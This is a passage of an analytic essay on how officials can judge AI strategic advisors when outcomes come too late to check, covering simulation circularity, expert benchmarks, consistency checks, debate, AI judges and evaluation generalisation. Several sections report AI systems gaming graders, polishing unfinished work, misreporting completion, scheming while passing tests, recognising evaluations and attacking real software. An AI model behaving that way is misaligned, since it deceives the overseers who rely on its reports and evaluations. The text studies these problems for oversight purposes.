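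Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that policy simulations cannot be validated in the way predictive models usually are, because nobody can observe the counterfactuals they are supposed to supply. They worry that a doubtful result, once in the policy record, will become the baseline for later models. They therefore want three conditions met before simulations inform policy. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, partly because the historical data behind them reflect past discrimination. Second, the people a simulation represents should help design and check it. Third, the record should show who made each important choice, and someone other than the commissioning body should validate the simulation.

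These conditions would make a simulation easier to challenge, which is useful when officials might hide a political choice behind a technical result. They would do less for strategic advice, because a rival government will not help to design a simulation of itself, and an independent validator would still not know what would have happened under a different decision.

### When similar models play the advisor and the world

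Scoring an AI advisor in a world simulated by a similar AI is circular. Suppose both models have learned from the same text that countries usually comply with a certain kind of treaty. The advisor recommends signing one because the rival will probably comply. The simulated rival does comply, so the advisor gets a high score, but this shows only that the two models agree.

Suppose the rival would actually comply 40% of the time, but the simulator and the first advisor both put the probability at 80%. A second advisor, with better judgement, puts it at 40%. The second advisor would have a lower, and therefore better, expected Brier score than the first in the real world, but a higher one in the simulation.

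| Advisor's forecast | Simulated world (80% comply) | Real world (40% comply) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

An official who chose by simulation would pick the wrong advisor. Running the simulation a million times would only measure the simulator's 80% more precisely. If the developer also trained the advisor on such results, that would strengthen the shared mistake.

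Using a simulator from another company helps less than it seems to. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related, because nearly all of them were trained on the web or on one another's output. Simulations of past crises also suffer from leakage, because a model playing the Soviet leader in 1962 was trained on accounts of him backing down.

The same worry applies whenever one AI grades another's work. El Lahib and colleagues used a single model both to find leaks and to make the forecasts, and acknowledged that it might misread a page the same way in both roles. They had two people label 134 of the pages, and the model's scores matched theirs on 76%. Forethought describes the general problem as a regress, in which small errors in the first AI judges might grow as later systems learn from them.

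Officials can reduce this circularity by checking the simulator against events that neither model has seen. If the simulated rival admits inspectors in March and the real one turns them away, officials learn something about the simulator, but only about its short-range behaviour. They can also have human experts play the rival. The experts will make mistakes too, but probably not always the same ones as the advisor. Experts are slow and expensive, so officials would get a few dozen games, while an AI simulator could supply thousands.

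## Judging the reasoning when the outcome is not yet known

Officials who cannot check an advisor's conclusions can still examine how it reached them. Courts often do this. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they agreed to sell it. The price was far above the shares' market price, so the shareholders seemed to have done well, but the directors had decided in a two-hour meeting without seeing any study of the company's value. Some scientific journals go further and accept a paper based on its research plan, before there are any results. Judging advice this early also rules out outcome bias, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

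Ozzie Gooen (2025) argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that people can verify strategic work better than sceptics think. The stronger methods are to score an AI's forecasts, test it in strategy games such as Civilization 5, and have it predict how particular experts would answer a question after deliberating. The lighter methods are to check its arguments for consistency and factual accuracy, compare answers from AI models of different sizes and computing budgets, check the mathematics of any model behind the advice, and demand detailed justification for unexpected claims. Gooen adds that AI has become good at writing simple, maintainable code even though nobody can verify those qualities perfectly. He also argues that people should be just as suspicious of most human advisors.

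### Asking experts

The obvious way to grade an argument is to ask experts in the field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can match experts' judgement of proposals for AI safety research, which are also hard to score by results.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the models had to pick the one that the researcher preferred. Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but only at its highest reasoning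 effort, and at low effort it agreed 48% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing.

The test has only 92 pairs, so luck alone can move a score by about ten points in either direction, and the pairs share only 50 proposals, so they are not independent. The comparison also favours the humans because the researchers could talk to one another and the models could not, as a reader of the *TASTE* announcement pointed out. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how closely each one had answered it, despite instructions not to. Part of the gap may therefore come from a flaw that developers can fix.

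Disagreement among the experts is a bigger problem for governments. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Discussion raised this to 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident, but agreement elsewhere stayed around chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experts on a treaty would probably disagree in similar ways. Even if they agreed, it would still be for ministers to decide how much economic growth to give up for safety.

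Even strong agreement with experts shows that an advisor is right only to the extent that the experts are. Suppose the experts answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An advisor that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will agree with them on

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of questions.

Another advisor has learned to imitate the experts and agrees with them 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. By the same arithmetic, it is right on only 66% of questions. A government that chose the advisor with the highest agreement score would choose the imitator. Higher agreement is associated with higher accuracy among advisors that reason independently, but a government cannot tell from the score alone which kind of advisor it has.

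Experts also judge plans less reliably than finished work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of ideas often flip once someone carries them out. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or an AI. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas on paper. Once the work was done, the scores of the AI's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, which scored higher on many measures.

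A low score on TASTE might therefore mean that a model judges proposals badly, that experts' opinions of untested proposals are a poor standard, or both. TASTE cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Looking for contradictions

If two of an advisor's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and nobody has to wait to find out. Suppose the advisor gives the rival a 60% chance of complying with the treaty. It puts the ten-year risk of a serious AI accident at 5% if the rival complies and 20% if the rival cheats. Together, these answers imply an overall risk of

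0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

When officials ask for the overall risk in a separate conversation, the advisor answers 7%. If ministers would sign only when the risk was below 10%, the advisor has given them grounds both to sign and to refuse.

Officials can run thousands of consistency checks in an afternoon. Lukas Fluri and colleagues tried them in 2023 and found that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse and then improving, even though a record cannot get worse. In the same study, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues automated these checks for forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, as measured by their Brier scores once the questions resolved.

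That connection holds for ordinary forecasting questions, but it could weaken if developers started training models to pass the checks. A consistent advisor can also be completely wrong. An advisor convinced that the rival would never cheat could answer every question in line with that belief, and one that set out to deceive could also keep its answers consistent.

A related check is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026) describes thousands of simulations in which leading language models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable business strategies, whatever the company's situation. Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular.

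Advice that stays the same when the situation changes isn't based on the situation. It may still often be right. If the fashionable strategy suits 60% of companies, a model that always recommends it will be right 60% of the time, and each recommendation will come with sensible-sounding reasons. The problem becomes obvious when someone compares a hundred reports, but an executive who reads only one is unlikely to notice it. Expert graders may miss it too, since many of them follow the same fashions.

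For the treaty, officials could write pairs of cases that differ only in one fact that should reverse the advice, such as whether inspectors may enter the rival's data centres. If the advisor recommends signing in both cases, officials learn of a flaw in its reasoning without waiting five years. They have to be confident, though, that the fact should matter.

### Debate before a judge

A reader working alone can miss a flaw that a motivated opponent would find. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either model. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

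In a debate on the treaty, the model in favour might claim that inspectors would catch most cheating. Its opponent might reply that a rival could train models in small data centres that the treaty exempts. They then narrow the dispute to how much computing power those centres could hold, which is the only point the judge has to settle. The theory behind this comes from computational complexity. A judge with limited time who reads a single written proof can decide the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide those in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins many kinds of long game.

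Experiments with real, imperfect debaters are fairly encouraging. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges answered 76% correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a single AI advisor assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. AI judges did better with debate on every type of task. But compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped them only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed.

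Some strategic questions resemble those stories. If a minister has not read a treaty's 300 pages of annexes, a debater can quote the clause that exempts small data centres. But no document records what a rival will do in four years, so a debate about that may be decided by which model argues better. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same problems. Debate would still be better than a conversation with one persuasive advisor. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, such a conversation led many participants to abandon correct answers.

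### Checking the claims one at a time

Officials can also break a recommendation into separate claims and check each one. Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will soon carry a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT each found the facts accurate and the logic sound. Mathematicians already verify AI-written proofs with software, and programmers run tests on AI-written code.

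The case for the treaty might contain claims about how many advanced chips the rival owns, how often inspectors caught violations under earlier treaties, and what the exempt data centres can do. Staff can look these up, which is how they would have caught the misidentified cargo on the Chinese ship. Other claims will prove true or false within months, and the advisor can attach a probability to each, but nobody can check the rest in time.

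Suppose the recommendation is sound only if ten claims are all true. Eight are factual, each with a 95% chance of being true, and two concern the rival's intentions, each with a 70% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

0.95⁸ × 0.7² = 0.66 × 0.49 = 33%.

If staff check the eight facts and find them all correct, the chance rises to 49%. That is a large improvement for a few days' work, but further fact-checking can't raise it higher. Ministers who see eight ticks out of ten on the checklist might feel far more than 49% confident.

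A list of claims also doesn't show what the advisor left out. Every sentence in a recommendation can be true while the recommendation ignores a better option. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a list of claims about air strikes could have been entirely accurate even if nobody had thought of a blockade. Officials can ask a different model, or a staff member assigned to argue the other side, to list what is missing, though they will never know whether that list is complete.

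### Forecasting a later verdict

Gooen has also suggested using future AI systems as judges. An AI recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees to have it rated on a numerical scale in ten years by whichever AI evaluator is most trusted then. Forecasters predict that rating now, and officials use the predictions to choose a strategy. The evaluation could come sooner if some AI passed an agreed standard before then.

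Using a later evaluator has an advantage over scoring outcomes. The evaluator would know what happened, but it could also consider what the advisor knew at the time, how much luck was involved and how the rejected options would probably have fared. It could even rate advice that nobody followed. Forecasters who expected a wiser evaluator would have little reason to reward advice merely for being fashionable or polished.

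But officials would have to trust the forecasts of the rating, which take ten years to resolve. *TastyBench* was an early attempt to have models predict a much simpler verdict, namely which research papers would gain citations faster. The leading models of 2025 were quite bad at it, although the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

A quicker version uses a panel of experts who study a recommendation for a month, much like the panels Muehlhauser suggested for vague forecasts. Suppose an AI predicts the panel's rating for each of 1,000 recommendations, and the panel then examines 50 chosen at random. The AI cannot predict which will be chosen, so it has reason to take care over all of them. After a month, officials know how well it predicts careful expert opinion. This would catch advice that seems good after ten minutes but not after a week of study, but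 it would still reward an imitator for copying the panel's mistakes.

### When advice looks better than it is

All these methods depend on a judge who can tell a good argument from a convincing one. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes working extensively with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. The models often skipped the trickier parts of a task and then presented a long list of what they had done. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

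These are one user's observations on unusually hard tasks, but they are still worrying for strategic advice, because officials who ask for 20 recommendations and take the most impressive one may mostly be selecting for polish. Suppose a reviewer's rating is the sum of a recommendation's quality and its polish, which vary independently and by equal amounts. A recommendation rated two points above average will typically be only one point better in quality. If polish varies twice as widely as quality, it will typically be only 0.4 points better.

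AI help can also make people more confident in their own plans. In the *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment, 976 managers worked on a strategic problem alone, with GPT-4o, or with three AI assistants designed for strategy. Both kinds of AI made the managers more confident. GPT-4o modestly improved the expert-rated quality of their work. The specialised assistants did not improve it on average, although they helped experienced managers. Highly educated managers, including those with PhDs, became more confident without producing better strategies.

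Blinded experts can sometimes distinguish how well a proposal is presented from how likely it is to succeed. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Officials could likewise score how well a recommendation reads separately from how likely it is to work, and have someone rewrite every recommendation in the same plain format before reviewers see it.

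Models may also be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Greenblatt had estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on work like the tasks he described. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it. Both conditions apply to advice on a treaty.

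### Sound advice that looks wrong

Reviewers can also reject good advice because it is strange. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, give the example of Ulysses Grant's plan in the American Civil War to attack Vicksburg from the rear in 1863 by marching deep into enemy territory without a supply line. William Sherman, an excellent general, thought the plan reckless, and by the military doctrine of the time he was right, but it worked. In 2016 Go masters first thought a famous move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Hill and Blair expect the most creative military advice from AI to be the hardest for commanders to understand, and they warn that an explanation may be a comforting story unrelated to how the AI reached its answer.

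Both examples come from a much larger set of strange ideas, most of which were bad. People remember Grant's march because it succeeded. *IdeaTaste* illustrates how hard it is to tell good strange ideas from bad ones. The experts gave their worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The researchers take the low ratings as a sign that these ideas were weaker, not that they were missed opportunities. They are probably right in most cases, but experts who undervalued unfamiliar ideas would have given the same ratings.

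Hill and Blair propose that commanders rely on agreement between AIs instead of on the AIs' explanations. Artillery crews fire only when independent calculations of the target match. Similarly, a commander could act when several independently developed AIs make the same recommendation. If the AIs disagreed, people would investigate why.

The value of agreement depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose two AIs are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If they share the same reasoning on half the questions, and so are right or wrong together on those, the figure drops to 75%. If they share it on every question, the figure is 70%, the same as for one AI alone. Modern models learn from much the same text, so the true figure is probably well below 84%. Agreement would also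 be little help in judging a strategy as original as Grant's, because other systems trained on the doctrine of the day would have sided with Sherman.

Checking claims separately may work better for such plans. The most alarming part of Grant's plan was that the army would have to feed itself from the countryside. But his troops had lived off the land for about two weeks the previous December, after Confederate cavalry destroyed his supply depot at Holly Springs. An advisor proposing something equally odd should be able to point to similar evidence. Sherman was not convinced by the plan but went along with it because he knew and trusted Grant, and that kind of trust usually takes years to earn.

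### Who checks the AI judges

Human experts are too slow to read everything an AI advisor can produce, so governments will be tempted to have other AIs grade its output. A single AI judge can be erratic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders, or over many judges, removes much of this noise. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites Doshi and colleagues (2025), who found that single AI evaluations of strategies were inconsistent and biased but became reliable when combined.

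Averaging does not help when all the judges make the same mistake, or when the advisor has learned what they like. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was finished, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers did better when he told them what to look for. They did worse when the AI under review wrote their instructions, a practice officials can easily avoid.

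The danger of Forethought's regress of AI judges depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Suppose the first judge approves a bad argument 5% of the time. If each new generation cuts that rate by a fifth, it falls to about 0.5% after ten generations, but if each raises it by a fifth, it reaches 31%. After one generation the rates would be 4% and 6%, so nobody would see much difference between the two cases.

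A system trained to please people could become steadily more persuasive without becoming more accurate. This danger is greatest for conceptual questions, where Forethought doubts that people can tell in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Forethought suggests collecting human judgements of wise decisions now, before AI does most of the work and human labelling becomes relatively expensive. It also wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such systems reach their conclusions.

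A government could keep a secret set of a few hundred strategic arguments with known flaws and test every new AI judge on them. This would reveal rising error rates early. But the test could include only flaws that people had already found, so judges could pass every year while getting worse at spotting other kinds of mistake.

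## Whether reliability in tests carries over to the decisions that matter

An advisor could pass every test described so far and still give bad advice on the treaty. Officials can score its short forecasts, its answers on past decisions and its handling of arguments with planted flaws. They then have to infer that it will do as well on a decision they can't score in time.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, suggest that an AI could build a strong record at forecasting and on hard reasoning questions whose answers people can later verify, as in mathematics. They write that the trust it earned there "could even generalise" to more controversial questions that are harder to check. Patients reason similarly when they accept an operation from a doctor who has treated their minor illnesses well.

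For the inference to work, several things have to be true:

- The test scores are genuine, and do not come from leaked answers or from graders the advisor has learned to please.
- The decision needs the same skills as the tests.
- The advisor uses those skills on the decision as fully and as honestly as it did in the tests.
- Where the decision depends on values, the advisor applies them in a way the government would accept.

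Suppose an advisor gets 90% of test questions right. Officials think there is a 60% chance that its skill carries over to treaties in full, and that otherwise it would get only 55% of treaty questions right. Their estimate for treaties should be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55% = 76%.

Another ten thousand test questions of the same kind would make the 90% figure more precise, but the estimate for treaties would stay at 76%. To raise that estimate, officials need evidence about the 60% figure.

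### When the skill does not carry over

The decision may take much more work than any test. Suppose the advisor makes a serious mistake in 1% of the steps of an analysis. It would get through a ten-step test question without a serious mistake 90% of the time, but a 200-step treaty analysis only 13% of the time. A good advisor catches many of its own mistakes, so the real decline may be smaller, but officials who set only ten-step questions would not learn how large it is. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt also worries that a large group of AIs working together for months could become deluded or turn into an echo chamber, which an hour's test of a single AI would not reveal.

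The decision may also be unlike anything in the tests. An advisor with a good record on arms control has learned mostly from treaties about missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count. A treaty on AI training must cover software that a rival can copy in minutes. If the advisor treats the two alike, its record won't show the mistake. Even a modest change in the question can matter, as when the models that forecast measles best two weeks ahead did worst at twenty weeks.

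Other decisions depend on how to apply a value in a situation nobody has faced. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophy as partly a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. One example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people still want it done in a way they would endorse. An AI that agrees with its users about ordinary cases of harm or fairness could disagree with them about unfamiliar ones.

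Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of extending human concepts as people would. The harder problem is making them disposed to do so. Tests help less here than in forecasting. Researchers who want to grade ten-year predictions can at least start with one-year predictions, but ethical questions never have an outcome to grade answers against. Researchers can measure what people come to agree on, but what people agree on may be wrong.

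Carlsmith's most worrying example, manipulation, applies directly to advisors. Suppose an advisor can describe the treaty accurately in two ways, and can predict that a minister will sign after hearing one and refuse after hearing the other. The advisor has to pick one. It can't simply ask the minister which to use, because the wording of that question will also affect the answer. Nobody has a well-developed account of which choices would count as manipulation.

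Carlsmith acknowledges that many philosophical mistakes do little damage and that an honest AI can often ask when it is unsure. He would leave most of the delicate questions until people have safe AIs to help with them. But he thinks manipulation is more urgent, because people working on those questions will be relying on AIs that are able to manipulate them.

### When the advisor is honest only in tests

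An advisor can't score higher on a fair test than its ability allows, so a high score is evidence of skill. Honesty is different, because an advisor that intends to mislead its user on one large decision can answer truthfully until then. Bayes' theorem shows what a set of test answers is worth:

odds of honesty after = odds before × P(answers | honest) / P(answers | dishonest)

Suppose officials start out 90% confident that the advisor is honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a dishonest advisor would give exactly the same test answers as an honest one, those answers are equally probable in either case. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million tests.

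Tests do help if dishonest advisors sometimes slip. A dishonest advisor that slips in 1% of tests has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a clean record would raise the odds that an advisor is honest from 9 to 1 to about 184 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. But officials rarely know how careful a dishonest advisor would be. Suppose they split their initial 10% doubt equally between a dishonest advisor that slips 1% of the time and one that never does. Then no number of clean tests can raise their confidence above 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%, because a dishonest advisor that never slips passes every test, just as an honest one does.

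An advisor can behave this way without a secret plan if training has taught it to give whatever answer its graders will approve. When graders can check the facts, they usually approve the true answer, so the advisor looks honest. It differs from an honest advisor mainly on questions like the treaty, where graders can't check the facts and approve the answer they find most convincing.

An advisor that deceives deliberately has the harder task of knowing when to start. It could wait for a decision so large that no test resembles it, or it could try to recognise the tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that leading models can distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance, and that each major developer's newest model does this better than its earlier ones. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for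 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

Officials could try to make the real decision look like a test. If they hid it among 99 invented decisions and the advisor couldn't tell them apart, an advisor that planned to lie about the real one would risk lying about the invented ones too, where officials might catch it. This could work for routine decisions that never become public, but it would be much harder for a widely reported treaty.

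### Greenblatt's tests for work that nobody can check

Greenblatt has the most detailed plan for testing AIs on work that people can't check. It is meant for handing AIs virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including the strategic decisions, which is a bigger step than taking their advice. But an AI that passed the tests would also be a good candidate for an advisor.

Greenblatt assumes that people have solved several problems by other means. One is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. He also sets aside tampering with the training data, attacks in which outsiders take control of the AI after testing, and changes in behaviour because the AI is obviously being tested. His plan therefore deals almost entirely with the failure of skill and effort, and leaves the equal-likelihood problem to others. These are large exclusions,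 and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

With those problems out of the way, Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test.

Testers could use an analogous field that people understand better, such as string theory. They would keep the field's later results out of the AI's training data, then see how far the AI gets starting from an early, confused stage of the subject. Greenblatt thinks this would allow the most thorough testing, but it is laborious to set up. He also suspects that doing well in such a field depends less on an AI's aims than making good strategic decisions does, and that strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples.

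In a work test, people give the AI real tasks from the field they want to hand over, starting with small ones they can check. Employers do this with job applicants, and it works fairly well because people have a good idea of how other people vary. They have much less experience of how AIs vary, so an AI could do good work for a month and still have a weakness that no human employee would have.

**Interviews and exams** are narrower, and might require the AI to reproduce expert judgements on a few conceptual problems or apply its rules in a very unusual case. They take few resources, but an AI's answers may not predict its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people's software during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. In simulated reruns, the model often attacked even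 in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

With honey pots, testers give the AI an easy chance to do something it shouldn't, such as cheating to get a high score, and see whether it does. This quickly catches the cruder kinds of bad goals, but an advisor that behaves well because it suspects a trap would also pass.

Two research groups, MIRI and CLR, have unpublished conceptual work on AI risk. Testers could ask an AI the same questions and see whether it reaches the same findings or improves on them. A government has much more of this material in its classified assessments, and the answers are unlikely to have leaked into training data. The test would still only compare the AI with the people who did the original work.

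One test is to take an AI that was never trained to forecast, give it large resources, and ask for the best forecasts it can produce. A good AI might train a copy of itself for the job, work out which questions deserve the most effort, and combine several methods. An ordinary forecasting score mostly measures a trained skill, but this test also shows whether the AI applies itself to a task it was never rewarded for, as strategic advice requires.

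Greenblatt would also run long trials. Before giving the AI a project, testers could give it another one a fifth as long, so that they would have to extrapolate only fivefold. He thinks checking the work is a bigger difficulty than length, since some conceptual projects that would take people years may also take years to check.

### Measuring how far good behaviour extends

The most ambitious part of Greenblatt's plan is an attempt to measure generalisation. Developers would train several versions of an AI, varying how well people supervise the training and how long the training tasks are. They would then test every version on longer tasks that are harder to check, using the best graders they have.

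Suppose one version of an advisor learns from graders who spend ten minutes on each recommendation, and another from graders who spend a week. Experts then study both versions' advice for a month. If the two do equally well, the advisor's quality doesn't depend much on how carefully people supervised it, which is some reason to expect good advice on questions nobody can supervise. If the ten-minute version does much worse, it has probably learned to exploit hurried graders, and the one-week version may have learned to exploit graders who have only a week. Greenblatt would like a graph that extends this relationship to harder and longer tasks, though he expects the real results to be messier.

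These experiments can also show whether developers have fitted the AI to the tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good training methods, and luck moves each test score by about three points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring method will typically score 5.6 points above average through luck alone. Most of that lead will disappear if the developer tests the method again on new, unrelated tests.

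Greenblatt expects all this to give "a decent amount of signal" but not "high levels of assurance". The signal lets developers compare methods and drop the ones that do worse, even if they can't tell how good the best one is. Assurance is harder because the AI will face tasks that people could not have checked, in a situation that developers can't safely try out even once. Some of its actions, such as building a more capable AI or lobbying a government, are too risky to rehearse. Many tests also depend on human graders, so developers may end up with an AI that imitates human judgement, including its mistakes. Greenblatt is very uncertain about how to turn test results into a probability that handing over will go well.

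He offers one workaround that suits governments. If strategic decisions turn out to be the only thing nobody can test, people can keep making them while AIs do the rest, and accept that this is slower.

### Starting from work that gives feedback

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, proposes using AIs that people can check to learn how to judge the ones they can't. The proposal concerns alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Some of this research is empirical, so researchers can train a model, look for deception and repeat the experiment. The rest is conceptual, including overall strategy and arguments about dangers that have not yet appeared, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith groups futurism and some political debate with this conceptual work, and thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such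 work.

His plan is to automate the empirical work first, up to the level of the best human researchers. Huge numbers of automated researchers could then run experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance enable readers to find them.

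Some of these experiments would improve judgements of the work itself, and others judgements of whatever produced it. Carlsmith compares this to evaluating a physics textbook, where a reader can study the claims or look into the authors' reputations and the review process. As the claims get harder to follow, the reader has to rely more on the second kind of evidence. For an AI, that mostly means learning how its behaviour generalises. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Success there is evidence that training on the levels they can grade would also work for level 3.

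The plan can look circular, since it seems to use AIs that can't yet do conceptual research to produce ones that can. Carlsmith replies that someone can build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics. That seems right, but people still have to know when they have succeeded. The step from level 2 to level 3 may also differ from the step from level 1 to level 2. A harder physics problem is often a longer version of an easier one, but a five-year treaty question may depend on something that never comes up in a five-week one, such as a change of government in the rival country.

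Carlsmith says scheming would badly damage the plan. A scheming AI could behave well on levels 1 and 2 so that people trusted it with level 3, or hold back good research it could do. People would then have to rely on checking the work itself, and he is more optimistic about doing that for empirical research than for conceptual research. Developers might therefore still get sound experiments from an AI they distrusted, including experiments on how to detect scheming, because other people could repeat them. But developers could not safely take strategic advice from such an AI.

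### What could make the inference stronger

Officials can test the advisor in many unrelated fields. Suppose they start out thinking that its skill is equally likely to carry over to new fields at any rate from 0% to 100%. If it succeeds in all ten fields they test, its chance of succeeding in the next is 11/12, or 92%. This assumes that the fields are independent and that the treaty is a typical eleventh field. If the ten successes provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the figure falls to 80%. The treaty also isn't typical, since officials chose the ten fields because they could check the answers, and an advisor that tells people what they want to hear would pass in all ten.

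Researchers can also compare ways of reasoning across fields, as they could across periods with the historical models. Greenblatt counts this as an advantage AIs have over people, who seldom leave enough forecasts to show how well their style of reasoning works. Suppose researchers compare two versions of an AI in ten fields, one that starts from how often similar events have happened and one that reasons from causes. If the difference in reasoning had no effect, the first version would do better in nine or more fields only about 1% of the time.

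A habit that works best in fields where results can be checked could still be the wrong one for a treaty. For example, projecting recent growth works well until the growth stops, and the test fields might include few cases where it does. Where researchers can't tell which habit is best, Greenblatt suggests combining several, with people choosing the weights. That protects against relying on one bad habit, but it relies again on human judgement where people are least sure of it.

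Evidence from inside the model could distinguish an honest advisor from a dishonest one even if no number of test answers could, because the two may produce identical answers in different ways. Suppose an advisor is 90% likely to be honest, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity flags 80% of dishonest advisors and 5% of honest ones. The probability that the advisor is honest rises to about 98% if the detector doesn't flag it, and falls to 36% if it does.

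Researchers have made some progress on the problem of models behaving differently in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that used a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, and could do so for all six models studied. Hua and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied a model trained to behave differently in tests and restored its ordinary behaviour during a test by adjusting its internal activity. If the same adjustment worked on an advisor, officials could see how it acts when it believes the decision is real.

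But establishing the 80% and the 5% requires advisors known to be dishonest, and so far researchers mostly have ones they made dishonest on purpose. A detector that works on those may miss a model that became dishonest in some other way, which is the same problem of generalisation. As Greenblatt points out, people would have to validate such methods through behaviour in other cases and then find a reason to think they transfer. Developers could also ruin a detector by training models until it stops flagging them, since the models might stay dishonest and learn to hide the signs.

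An AI's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Neither kind of evidence can reveal a plan that does not exist yet. An advisor might be sincere throughout its tests and begin to mislead its user only after months of work on a decision unlike any it had seen. Officials would therefore have to keep checking the advisor while they used it, but a government that rents its advisor from a company can examine the model's internals only if the company allows it.

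## Whether trust can be warranted in time during a rapid takeoff

Whether officials have enough evidence about an advisor in time depends on how soon the large decisions arrive and how soon the evidence does. A rapid takeoff speeds up the decisions much more than the evidence.

### How soon the decisions arrive

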